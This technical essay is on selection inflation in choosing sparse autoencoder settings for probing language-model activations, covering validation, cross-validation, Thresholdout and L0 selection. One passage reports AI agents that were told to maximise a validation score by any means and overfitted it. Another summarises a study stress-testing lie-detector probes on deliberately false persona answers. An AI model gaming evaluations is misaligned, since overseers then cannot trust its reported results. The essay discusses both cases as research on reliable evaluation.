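Mistakes that all the candidates share add nothing to selection inflation. Mania and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are. They define similarity as the share of examples on which two models are both right or both wrong. Across 66 ImageNet models, the average similarity was 85%; it would have been 62% if the models made mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

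At the average ImageNet accuracy of 75.6%, a similarity of 85% corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.6, by the earlier formula for two probes that disagree. Mania and colleagues also ran an automatic search over network designs on CIFAR-10, where 20 random candidates had a similarity of 97.5%. Their similarity was higher because they were more accurate. At their accuracy of 96.8%, models would agree on 93.8% of images even if their mistakes were independent, so the error correlation is again about 0.6.

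A correlation of 0.6 between errors makes the inflation 37% lower than it would be with independent errors. The earlier SAE examples assumed a correlation of 0.9, which makes it 68% lower, so they may have understated the inflation.

Mania and colleagues also prove a guarantee that accounts for similarity between models. On ImageNet, it allows four times as many models to be tested with the same one-point margin of error. For the same number of models, the margin is only about 4% narrower, because it grows so slowly with the number of models. Similarity reduces the average inflation more than it narrows the guaranteed margin.

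Mania and colleagues leave open whether models for other kinds of tasks are as similar. There is reason to expect similar errors from probes on SAEs at a single layer, because they all start from the same activations and are trained to detect the same concept. If a sentence's activation doesn't represent the concept clearly, most of the probes will misclassify it. Probes at different layers start from different activations, so their errors should be less similar.

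Suppose the mistakes of two settings have a correlation of 0.9 if the settings share a layer and 0.6 if they don't. With 300 test examples and equally good settings, the highest-scoring of 15 settings at one layer scores about 1.3 points too high. Searching 60 settings across four layers doubles this to about 2.6 points. One-latent probes may make different mistakes even at neighbouring settings, because they depend heavily on which latents each SAE learned.

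### Two classes instead of a thousand

Feldman and colleagues showed that the majority-vote attack is harder when there are more classes. With two classes, even a classifier that scores below average is useful, because the attacker can reverse it. With a thousand classes, a random guess is almost always wrong, and knowing that an answer is wrong still leaves 999 possibilities. For $m$ classes, $n$ examples and $k$ submissions, they prove that no attacker without prior knowledge of the labels can gain more than the order of

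$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log n}{n\,m}}$$

as long as $k$ is well below $n/m$. The same inflation therefore takes at least about $m/2$ times as many submissions as with two classes.

They also attacked ImageNet with about 5,200 submissions, starting from a network with 75.1% accuracy. The attack gained 0.42 points when it used the network's probabilities for all 1,000 classes as a guide. It gained 1.44 points when it changed only the answers on the 10,000 images where the network was least confident, and 3.0 points when it also chose only between the network's two most likely classes for each image.

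Most SAE probing tasks are binary. Kantamneni and colleagues used only yes-or-no labels because researchers mostly think of a latent as detecting whether a concept is present. Delisle and Tan included news topics and emotions, but these have only a handful of classes. SAE studies therefore get almost none of the protection that comes from having many classes.

Having many classes limits the inflation that comes from using test scores to build a new classifier. Losing that protection doesn't affect someone who picks the best of 60 existing probes, because the number of classes doesn't enter the formula for how much the chosen probe's score is inflated. It would matter to a researcher who used test scores to decide which probes to combine in a vote.

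### Hundreds of test examples

ImageNet's 50,000 test images keep the noise in a typical model's score to about 0.2 points, a twelfth of the noise with 300 sentences.

The retest on re-collected CIFAR-10 images shows the effect of test-set size with the same models. Choosing the best of 30 settings on those 2,000 images gave a score 0.39 points higher than choosing on validation data did. On the original test halves of 11,040 images, the gap was 0.12, so it was 3.2 times as large on the smaller set. The inflation formula predicts a factor of 3.4, partly because the new set is smaller and partly because its images are harder.

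A study of one SAE task is at the unfavourable end of this range. Kantamneni and colleagues' test sets have as few as 100 examples, and Delisle and Tan use up to 500 per class, or 1,000 for a yes-or-no task. A study that chooses one setting by its average over all 113 tasks is much better placed, with about 220,000 test labels, more than four times as many as ImageNet.

### Whether one setting clearly wins

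Fregonara and colleagues attribute the small gaps largely to runs in which the same setting was best on both halves. This happened 13–48% of the time, compared with the roughly 3% expected if all 30 settings had been equally good.

The wide ranges they searched probably helped. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate could be anything from 0.005 to 0.5, and on MNIST-1D the highest value was a thousand times the lowest. Many settings drawn at random from such ranges train badly and have no chance of being selected. On the language tasks, the range was much narrower and centred on published recipes, and the halves agreed less often. Fregonara and colleagues attribute this to those tasks' small evaluation sets and noisy training, which would also reduce agreement.

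An SAE search over widths and values of L0 resembles the language tasks more than the image tasks. Published SAEs include no equivalent of a model trained with a disastrous learning rate, and their scores usually lie within two or three points of each other. Suppose one of 60 SAEs is better than the rest, which are all equal, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. With 300 validation and 300 test examples, the better SAE scores highest on both sets in about 42% of searches if its lead is two points, but in only about 4% if its lead is one point.

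Accuracy varies more between layers, so almost any test set will rule out an unsuitable one. The choice among settings at the good layers still depends on small differences.

### Short descriptions

The earlier bounds also imply that a model can't be badly overfitted if a short description is enough to rebuild it. The description can leave out anything an expert knew before the test set existed, because that knowledge can't depend on the test labels.

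Bertran and colleagues tested whether ordinary research results are this compressible, using AI agents as the experts. One agent made up to several hundred attempts to improve a model, guided by validation scores. Another summarised the resulting strategy in 32 tokens. A fresh agent received only that summary, some starter code and the training data, and tried to match the original performance. It came within 5% of that performance in 38 of 41 cases across eight datasets. In a separate example, a recipe for training a language model with about 30 non-standard choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not when compressed to 8.

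Bertran and colleagues also tested a case where compression should fail. They gave the agents full access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was over 10% better than the result on held-out data. A fresh agent given a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the validation result in every one of those 38 cases, but in only 6 of the other 64.

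This is good evidence that ordinary strategies are simple, but the formal guarantee is weak. With a 32-token summary, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a validation set of 5,000 examples, the 95% margin is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, since it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense.

An SAE setting needs a much shorter description, because identifying one of 60 settings takes less than six bits. This rules out very large inflation of the measured accuracy, but inflation of a few points is still possible, because picking the luckiest of 60 probes takes just as few bits.

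The protection disappears if the researcher also edits the probe after looking at test results. Deciding separately whether to keep each of 128 latents takes 128 bits, which raises the bound on the inflation from 8.3 points to 38 with 300 test examples. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the latents on training data.

Rebuilding an SAE from its description is also a less clear test than it was for the agents. The new SAE will have different latents, so a lower score could mean that the old one was lucky on the test set or that its latents really were better.

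### Responding only to clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's explanation, that researchers in effect use the Ladder, has some new support. Bertran and colleagues' agents did at least as well on all eight datasets when told only whether each attempt had set a new record, so they evidently didn't need detailed scores to find good models.

However, SAE researchers usually see far more than new records, so this explanation is weaker for their studies. In Allouah and Duchi's deliberate attacks, seeing results on each criterion instead of only overall records roughly doubled the 90th-percentile gap between reused and held-out scores, from 4.1 to 8.4 points when averaged over four benchmarks.

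### How much inflation to expect

The table sums up which reasons carry over to SAE studies.

| Reason for mild overfitting | One task | One setting chosen for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates make similar mistakes | Probably, more within a layer than across layers | Probably |
| Many classes | No | No |
| Large test set | Usually not | Yes, after pooling |
| One setting clearly best | Sometimes for layer, rarely for width or L0 | More often, because pooled scores are less noisy |
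| Short description of the choice | Yes, for a list fixed in advance | Yes |
| Response only to clear improvements | Doubtful, since all scores are visible | Doubtful |

The figures below turn these judgements into a rough range. They are inferred from the earlier formula, not measured on SAEs, and assume a search over 60 settings with true accuracies around 0.80. The low end assumes that errors have a correlation of 0.9 and that true accuracies typically differ from their average by two points. The high end assumes a correlation of 0.6 and a typical difference of half a point.

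| Study | Likely inflation (points) |
|---|---|
| One task, 100 test examples | 1.6–5.8 |
| One task, 300 test examples | 0.6–3.2 |
| One task, 1,945 test examples | 0.1–1.0 |
| 113 tasks of that size, a separate setting for each | 0.1–1.0 |
| 113 tasks of that size, one setting for all | Under 0.2 |

We can check the range against the 36,000-model experiment, where inflation was between a quarter and a half of what equal, independent settings would produce. If the same is true of SAE searches, the best score on 300 examples is 1.4 to 2.5 points too high, which is within the range. The inflation could exceed the range if the test set is built from a few documents or templates.

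### Reported accuracy and rankings

Inflation of one or two points matters most when a method is compared with a fixed baseline. When every method got the same search in the 36,000-model experiment, the inflation almost completely cancelled out, although weaker models usually gained slightly more. On MRPC, a true difference of ten points between two networks would appear as about nine if both were tuned on the test set.

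A test set is more likely to rank candidates wrongly when their accuracies are close. If two SAE probes truly differ by one point, a test set of 300 examples puts them in the wrong order 17% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and 31% of the time when the correlation is 0.6. If they truly differ by five points, the order is wrong less than 1% of the time at either correlation. The stable rankings on re-collected benchmarks such as ImageNetV2 came from models whose accuracies spanned tens of points, so they are little evidence that rankings of two variants of one SAE design would be stable.

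Comparing the variants on an untouched test set of the same size would lead to just as many such mistakes. More test examples reduce the sampling error, but they don't help if the winner depends on the training seed, as Chanin found it did for close variants on several tests. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each new SAE design at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines. Leading at most of those values is better evidence for a variant than having the single highest score.

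## How to choose settings and keep the test valid

Selection inflation disappears if the labels used to choose the SAE are not also used to compute its final score. A researcher can take the labels for choosing from the task itself or from other tasks, and can choose L0 by a rule that uses no labels. Each method has a drawback, and none guarantees a good SAE.

### A separate validation set

The simplest method is to fit a probe on each of the 60 SAEs with the training examples, score all 60 on the validation set, and score only the winner on the test set. The test score is then unbiased, however many settings the researcher tried. The drawback is that the validation examples can't also be used for testing.

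The method can still choose badly when the validation set is small. The earlier formula for the real gain from choosing shows by how much. For 60 SAEs whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point around 0.80, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, it gives:

| Validation examples | Expected gain over a random SAE (points) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 |
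| Unlimited | 2.3 |

A researcher who uses 50 validation examples to choose an SAE gets only half of the possible gain. A recommended SAE that is 1.5 points better than average would be a better choice, and the researcher could then use the 50 labels for training.

### Nested cross-validation

When labels are scarce, each example can take a turn in every role. For 60 SAEs and five-fold splits, nested cross-validation works as follows:

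1. Divide the labelled examples into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining examples into five inner parts. For each of the 60 SAEs, pick the $k$ latents and fit the regression on four inner parts, then score the probe on the fifth. Do this five times, so that each inner part is scored once, and average the scores.
3. Take the SAE with the highest average, refit its probe on all the examples outside the outer part, and score it on the outer part.
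4. Repeat for the other four outer parts and average the five scores.

This takes 5 × (60 × 5 + 1) = 1,505 probe fits. The SAEs stay the same throughout because they were trained without labels.

No probe is tested on examples used to choose or fit it, so the average is not inflated. The average may slightly underestimate the final probe's accuracy, because each round fits its probe on only four-fifths of the labels. Varma and Simon found that nested cross-validation gave error estimates close to the true error on gene-activity data for which ordinary cross-validation had given estimates that were far too low.

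The result describes the whole search rather than any one SAE, because each of the five rounds may choose a different SAE. To get a single SAE, the researcher runs the inner search once more on all the examples. If the rounds choose SAEs from different layers, that is also a sign that the researcher can't distinguish the layers using these labels.

Picking the $k$ latents before splitting the data invalidates the test, because the test labels influence the choice. If all 131,000 latents were coin flips, the one that best matched 1,000 random labels would still agree with about 57% of them, and it would keep that advantage across the folds. Examples that share a person, document or template also have to stay in the same part of the split, or the probe can score well by recognising the source.

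### Choosing on other tasks

A researcher with many tasks can choose the SAE without any labels from the task that tests it. Let $a_{j,u}$ be the accuracy of setting $j$ on task $u$. For each of the 113 tasks $t$, the procedure picks the setting with the best average on the other 112 and records its score on $t$:

$$\hat{\jmath}(t) = \arg\max_j \frac{1}{112}\sum_{u \ne t} a_{j,u}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{113}\sum_t a_{\hat{\jmath}(t),\,t}$$

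If the tasks use separate texts, this score has no selection inflation. The procedure hardly changes the number, since choosing one setting by its average over all 113 tasks inflates the score by only about 0.2 points. It matters more because it lets the researcher claim that the SAE works on a new task without tuning on that task. The choice still used about 218,000 labels from the other tasks, so the baselines should be allowed to use the same labels.

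The procedure finds a setting that is good on average, which may be wrong for a task that needs an unusual layer or width. Settings can also transfer poorly, as they did between datasets in Locatello and colleagues' disentanglement experiments. If several tasks label the same texts, the researcher should leave them all out together.

### Thresholdout

The methods so far suit a fixed list of settings. Someone who wants to keep designing new SAEs after seeing test results needs a test set that stays valid under repeated use. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout, like the Ladder, achieves this by limiting how much each answer reveals about the test set.

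The researcher works freely with an open dataset, while a program controls access to a holdout set. The program has a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. It draws all its noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero.

1. Draw noise $\gamma$ with scale $2\sigma$ and set the working threshold to $\hat{T} = T + \gamma$.
2. When the researcher submits a probe, compute its accuracy on the open data and on the holdout data.
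3. Draw new noise $\eta$ with scale $4\sigma$ and check whether the two accuracies differ by more than $\hat{T} + \eta$.
4. If they don't, return the accuracy on the open data, which the researcher could already calculate.
5. If they do, return the holdout accuracy plus noise of scale $\sigma$, reduce $B$ by one, and draw a new working threshold.
6. Stop answering when $B$ reaches zero.

Only submissions that have overfitted the open data use up the budget $B$. For $m$ adaptive submissions and answers within $\tau$ of the truth, the holdout set needs on the order of $\sqrt{B}\,\ln m/\tau^2$ examples, leaving out constants and smaller factors. With 60 submissions, a budget of 10 and a margin of five points, that is about 5,200 examples before the constant. An ordinary grid search tests a fixed list of SAEs. For a list of 60, the earlier margin formula gives only about 1,560 examples to put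 every score within five points of its true value with 95% confidence, so Thresholdout is a poor choice for such a search.

It also fails on small datasets. If the open and holdout sets have 300 examples each, a probe that hasn't overfitted will still have accuracies on the two sets that differ by more than four points 22% of the time. With a threshold of four points, such probes would use up a budget of 10 after about 45 submissions, and the added noise would use it up sooner.

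### When the validation data come from the wrong source

Even a large validation set can lead to a bad choice if the examples that matter later are of a different kind. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models to test lie detectors. Half were truthful, and half came from the same models playing a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The detectors were probes from earlier work that predict from a model's activations whether its answer is honest.

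For each probe, the team held out some of its training data as a validation set and took the earliest layer with the highest validation AUC. On Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 80 layers, this gave layers between 18 and 34 for most probes but layers 4 and 5 for two of them. One of these two learns from facts that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other learns from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", answered with yes and with no. For both, the team substituted a later layer that did best on a separate labelled role-play dataset. The table gives the AUC of each probe at both layers:

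| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Question probe, layer 5 | Question probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers under a neutral prompt, false ones under the persona's | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Both under the persona's prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| The false answer is the likelier text | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| The false answer fits the persona's belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
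| The false answer obeys the instructions | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

Seven of the ten scores at the early layers are close to 0.5, which is chance level. For the instruction probe, this is probably because the validation examples were too easy. Even an early layer can encode whether the prompt asked for honesty, and the rule picks the first layer with the top score.

The later layers score higher in five of the ten comparisons and lower in the other five, so they are not a clear improvement. An AUC of 0.170 is worse than guessing, because the probe usually rates the false answer as more honest. Probes at sensible middle layers had similar trouble. One that uses the question "Did you lie?" had an AUC of 0.901 when the true and false answers followed different prompts, but 0.328 when both followed the persona's prompt. Choosing the layer better won't fix a probe that has learned obedience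 instead of truth, and validation data won't reveal the mistake if its honest answers are also the obedient ones.

Von Klinski and colleagues got better results by training a probe on data that included examples where the instructions require the false answer. It scored 0.976 with both answers under the persona's prompt. Its perfect scores on the last three tests in the table are weaker evidence, because the team designed the training data to remove the confusions those tests measure.

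A researcher who expects the data to change should therefore include some of that change in the validation set. The latent that recognised "living room" in English sentences but not in French ones would pass any English validation set. A few labelled French sentences would reveal the failure, though the final test would need different French sentences to remain valid.

The validation score also has to measure what the probe will be used for. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose layers for detection by cross-validated AUC and judged the probes mainly on data from other sources. The best layer depended on the behaviour and the data. Adding a direction could change the model's behaviour most at a layer well before the one where that direction detected the behaviour best.

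### Choosing L0 without labels

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) propose a way to choose L0 from the SAE's own directions. They argue that there is a correct L0 for a given SAE and training text, and that an SAE trained at another value mixes several concepts into one latent.

Take $b$ activations $x_i$ and an SAE with $M$ latents. For each activation and each latent's direction $d_j$ (scaled to length 1), calculate the projection

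$$q_{ij} = d_j \cdot (x_i - b_{\text{dec}})$$

When all $bM$ projections are sorted from largest to smallest, $s_n$ is the value at position $n \times b$. On average, $n$ directions per activation have a projection at least this large. The rule is to train SAEs at many values of L0 and choose the SAE with the smallest $s_n$.

In the simplest case, the concepts are at right angles to each other and each direction stands for exactly one concept. An activation containing 11 concepts then has a large projection onto 11 directions and none onto the rest, so $s_n$ is close to zero for any $n$ well above 11. If directions mix concepts, many more of them overlap with each activation, and $s_n$ rises. The number $n$ has to be larger than any plausible L0, and values up to about half the width seem to work.

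Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average. They trained SAEs with an L0 from 2 to 25, and $s_n$ was smallest at 11 for both values of $n$ they tried. The curve is nearly flat just above 11, so the rule is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than one that is slightly too high.

Choosing by reconstruction error would have favored mixed directions over the correct ones. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 learned mixed directions and had an error of 2.73, while the correct directions, limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. An earlier forum post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, found the same problem with 20 concepts, about five of them active. At an L0 of 4, the mixed directions had an error of 0.42 and the correct ones 0.53.

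For a real model, they trained SAEs of width 32,000 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with L0 at every multiple of 10 up to 250 and at wider steps up to 2,500. The statistic was smallest at an L0 of about 200–250 for $n = 700$ and $n = 10{,}000$. The SAEs also did best on the probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues at an L0 of about 200–250, whether the probes used one latent or 16. The rule therefore needs no labels, but it does require at least 25 training runs. It does not determine the layer or the width.

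### Whether the agreement brings labels back in

Calculating $s_n$ takes no labels, but the main reason to trust it on a language model is that it agreed with results on labelled tasks. Few people would use the rule if $s_n had been lowest at 50 and the probing score highest at 225. A researcher who applies the rule to one of those same tasks is therefore relying slightly on that task's labels.

This can hardly inflate a score. The labels affected only the decision whether to trust the rule, which was based on pooled results from more than a hundred tasks. There was also little room to adjust the rule, because two very different values of $n$ gave the same answer. For a new task and a new model, the labels don't affect the choice.

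A bigger concern is that the agreement comes from one layer of one model. In Ghosh and colleagues' results at the same layer, an L0 of about 80 did better than one of about 160 for most types of SAE when probing with one latent on SAEBench's default tasks. Noise or differences in tasks, widths and scores may explain the conflict, but it shows that the best L0 for probing is not always 200–250. The later conference abstract of *Sparse but Wrong* is also more cautious than the first version, presenting the statistic as a proxy that "can help guide the search".

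A correct L0 does not guarantee correct latents either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 equally common concepts in 100 dimensions, and gave each SAE the true width and the true L0 of 20. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the concepts, but a BatchTopK SAE, the type Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. With so many concepts in so few dimensions, unrelated directions overlap, which also weakens the reasoning behind $s_n$.

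Others think that the best L0 depends on the purpose, as Karvonen and colleagues found when they compared different kinds of test. One reason is that a latent that is active more often misses fewer cases of its concept but raises more false alarms. *SynthSAEBench* shows this trade-off between recall and precision as L0 changes, even though its artificial activations have a known L0 of 34.

Chanin later found that two measures of true quality on these activations need not peak at the same L0. The SAE's directions still closely match the true ones at a high L0, but its latents switch on and off less accurately once L0 passes a clear best value. A sparse probe can learn its own cut-off for a latent that is active too often, so probing tasks may tolerate a high L0 that would be harmful in other uses.

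The two views are compatible in practice. An L0 far below the right range seems to damage the latents for every purpose, and $s_n$ can detect this problem without labels. Within a reasonable range, the best choice probably depends on the task and can be made using validation labels.

### Random SAEs as a control

An SAE with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that match a label by chance, and searching over 60 SAEs makes finding such a match more likely. Running the same search on SAEs that have learned little or nothing shows how much accuracy the search can produce without learned concepts.

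Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one half restricted. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and never changed. In another, they could move only slightly from their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In the last, the encoder's weights were random and fixed. Each version went through the same five values of L0, from 80 to 320, as the fully trained SAEs. The table shows probing accuracy for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

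| SAE | Layer 12, 1 latent | Layer 12, 5 latents | Layer 19, 1 latent | Layer 19, 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
| Nearly fixed decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.812 |

Korznikov and colleagues say the restricted SAEs match the trained ones, but that claim is too strong for probing. With one latent, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons, and with five latents it led by 5 to 13 points in the table. The restricted SAEs also had a small advantage, because the team used the better of two ways to initialise each version. Still, because a restricted SAE can score 0.80, an accuracy of 0.80 is weak evidence that an SAE has learned concepts.

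Chanin tested an SAE with random weights. A single threshold gave it an L0 of 124.5, almost the same as the 124.7 of the Gemma Scope SAE it replaced. On a reduced version of SAEBench's probing test, with three datasets and five latents, the random SAE had an accuracy of 0.744 and the trained one 0.858. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the random SAE's gain over guessing was roughly two-thirds of the trained SAE's. When Chanin shuffled the trained SAE's decoder, its accuracy barely changed, at 0.857. Sparse probes use only the encoder's output, so their accuracy is no evidence that the decoder's directions are right.

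Neither study searched over 60 settings for a single task, but the method is simple to extend. For every setting in the grid, the researcher builds a random SAE with the same L0 as the trained one, then uses the same labels to choose the best random SAE and the best trained SAE. The difference between their scores on untouched test data is what training the SAEs contributed. Their scores on the data used to choose them are harder to compare, because random SAEs may make more varied mistakes, which would inflate their best score more. With 300 examples, the best of 60 scores is 1.7 points too high when the SAEs' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and 3.4 points too high when the correlation is 0.6.

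Another check is to shuffle the labels before the search begins. No probe can then truly do better than guessing, so if the final score on balanced classes is clearly above 50% over repeated shuffles, the procedure has a leak.

### What to report

A paper should report the validation scores for every setting in the grid, not just the best one. In the sweep by Korznikov and colleagues, the gap between trained and restricted SAEs ranged from 0.1 to 7 points depending on the setting. Reporting a single L0 could have made the trained SAEs look either useless or clearly better than the restricted ones.

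The paper should also state how many settings the researcher tried, including any abandoned after seeing their scores, because the inflation in the winning score depends on that number. It should say which labels the researcher used to choose the winning setting, and whether the baselines had the same labels, the same choice of layers and a similarly broad search.

Choosing L0 in a separate pilot run with its own training seed is a good habit because it prevents one lucky training run from determining both the setting and the result. But if the researcher scores the pilot on the evaluation tasks, the choice of L0 still depends on those tasks' labels.

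How the settings were selected can matter when a result is close. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, compared a new kind of SAE, which has no encoder, with standard ones at "selected target sparsities". With one latent, the new SAE had an average accuracy of 0.789 over 113 tasks, and the best standard one had 0.774 at the largest width. Selecting the sparsities on those tasks would have favoured the standard SAEs, but only slightly, because the accuracy is averaged over so many tasks. Selecting them by some other measure could have given the standard SAEs an L0 that is poor for probing. In the results of Ghosh and colleagues, doubling L0 typically changed one-latent accuracy by two points, which is more than the new SAE's lead of 1.5 points.

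### A protocol for one task with 1,000 labelled examples

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labelled sentences and 60 SAEs, and wants to know whether a sparse probe that uses 16 latents can match the accuracy of a baseline probe.

1. Before looking at any scores, write down the 60 settings, the number of latents, the regression penalty and the measure of accuracy. Name one recommended SAE as the default.
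2. Set aside 300 sentences at random as the test set, keeping sentences from the same document or template together.
3. On the other 700, run five-fold cross-validation for each of the 60 SAEs. Pick the latents again within every fold. Keep the SAE with the highest average accuracy.
4. Run the same search, with the same folds, for 60 baseline probes (15 penalty values at each of the four layers) and for 60 random SAEs with matching widths and L0.
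5. Refit the three winners and the default SAE's probe on all 700 sentences, and score these four probes once on the test set.

The searches take 3 × 60 × 5 = 900 probe fits, plus four at the end. Cross-validation uses all 700 sentences to choose the settings. This gains about 2.1 points over a random SAE, compared with 1.7 for a fixed validation set of 200 sentences, according to the formula behind the first table in this section.

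Suppose the test accuracies are 0.85 for the baseline, 0.83 for the chosen SAE, 0.82 for the default SAE and 0.76 for the random one. If the baseline and the chosen SAE disagree on 10% of the 300 test sentences, the standard error of their difference in accuracy is $\sqrt{0.10/300}$, or 1.8 points. A reliable difference would have to be about 3.6 points, so the two-point gap is too small to show which is better. The chosen SAE's seven-point lead over the random one is reliable even if those two disagree on 20% of sentences, because the threshold is then about 5.1 points.

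Nested cross-validation on all 1,000 sentences would lower the 3.6 points to about 2, or slightly more because the rounds share training data. It would take 1,505 fits per method and compare the searches instead of two particular probes.

The researcher would report all four test scores, the cross-validation scores of all 180 candidates, and the number of labels used for fitting and choosing, which was 700. If the results suggest a new idea, such as averaging latents over all tokens, testing it fairly requires new labels because the 300 test sentences have already influenced it.
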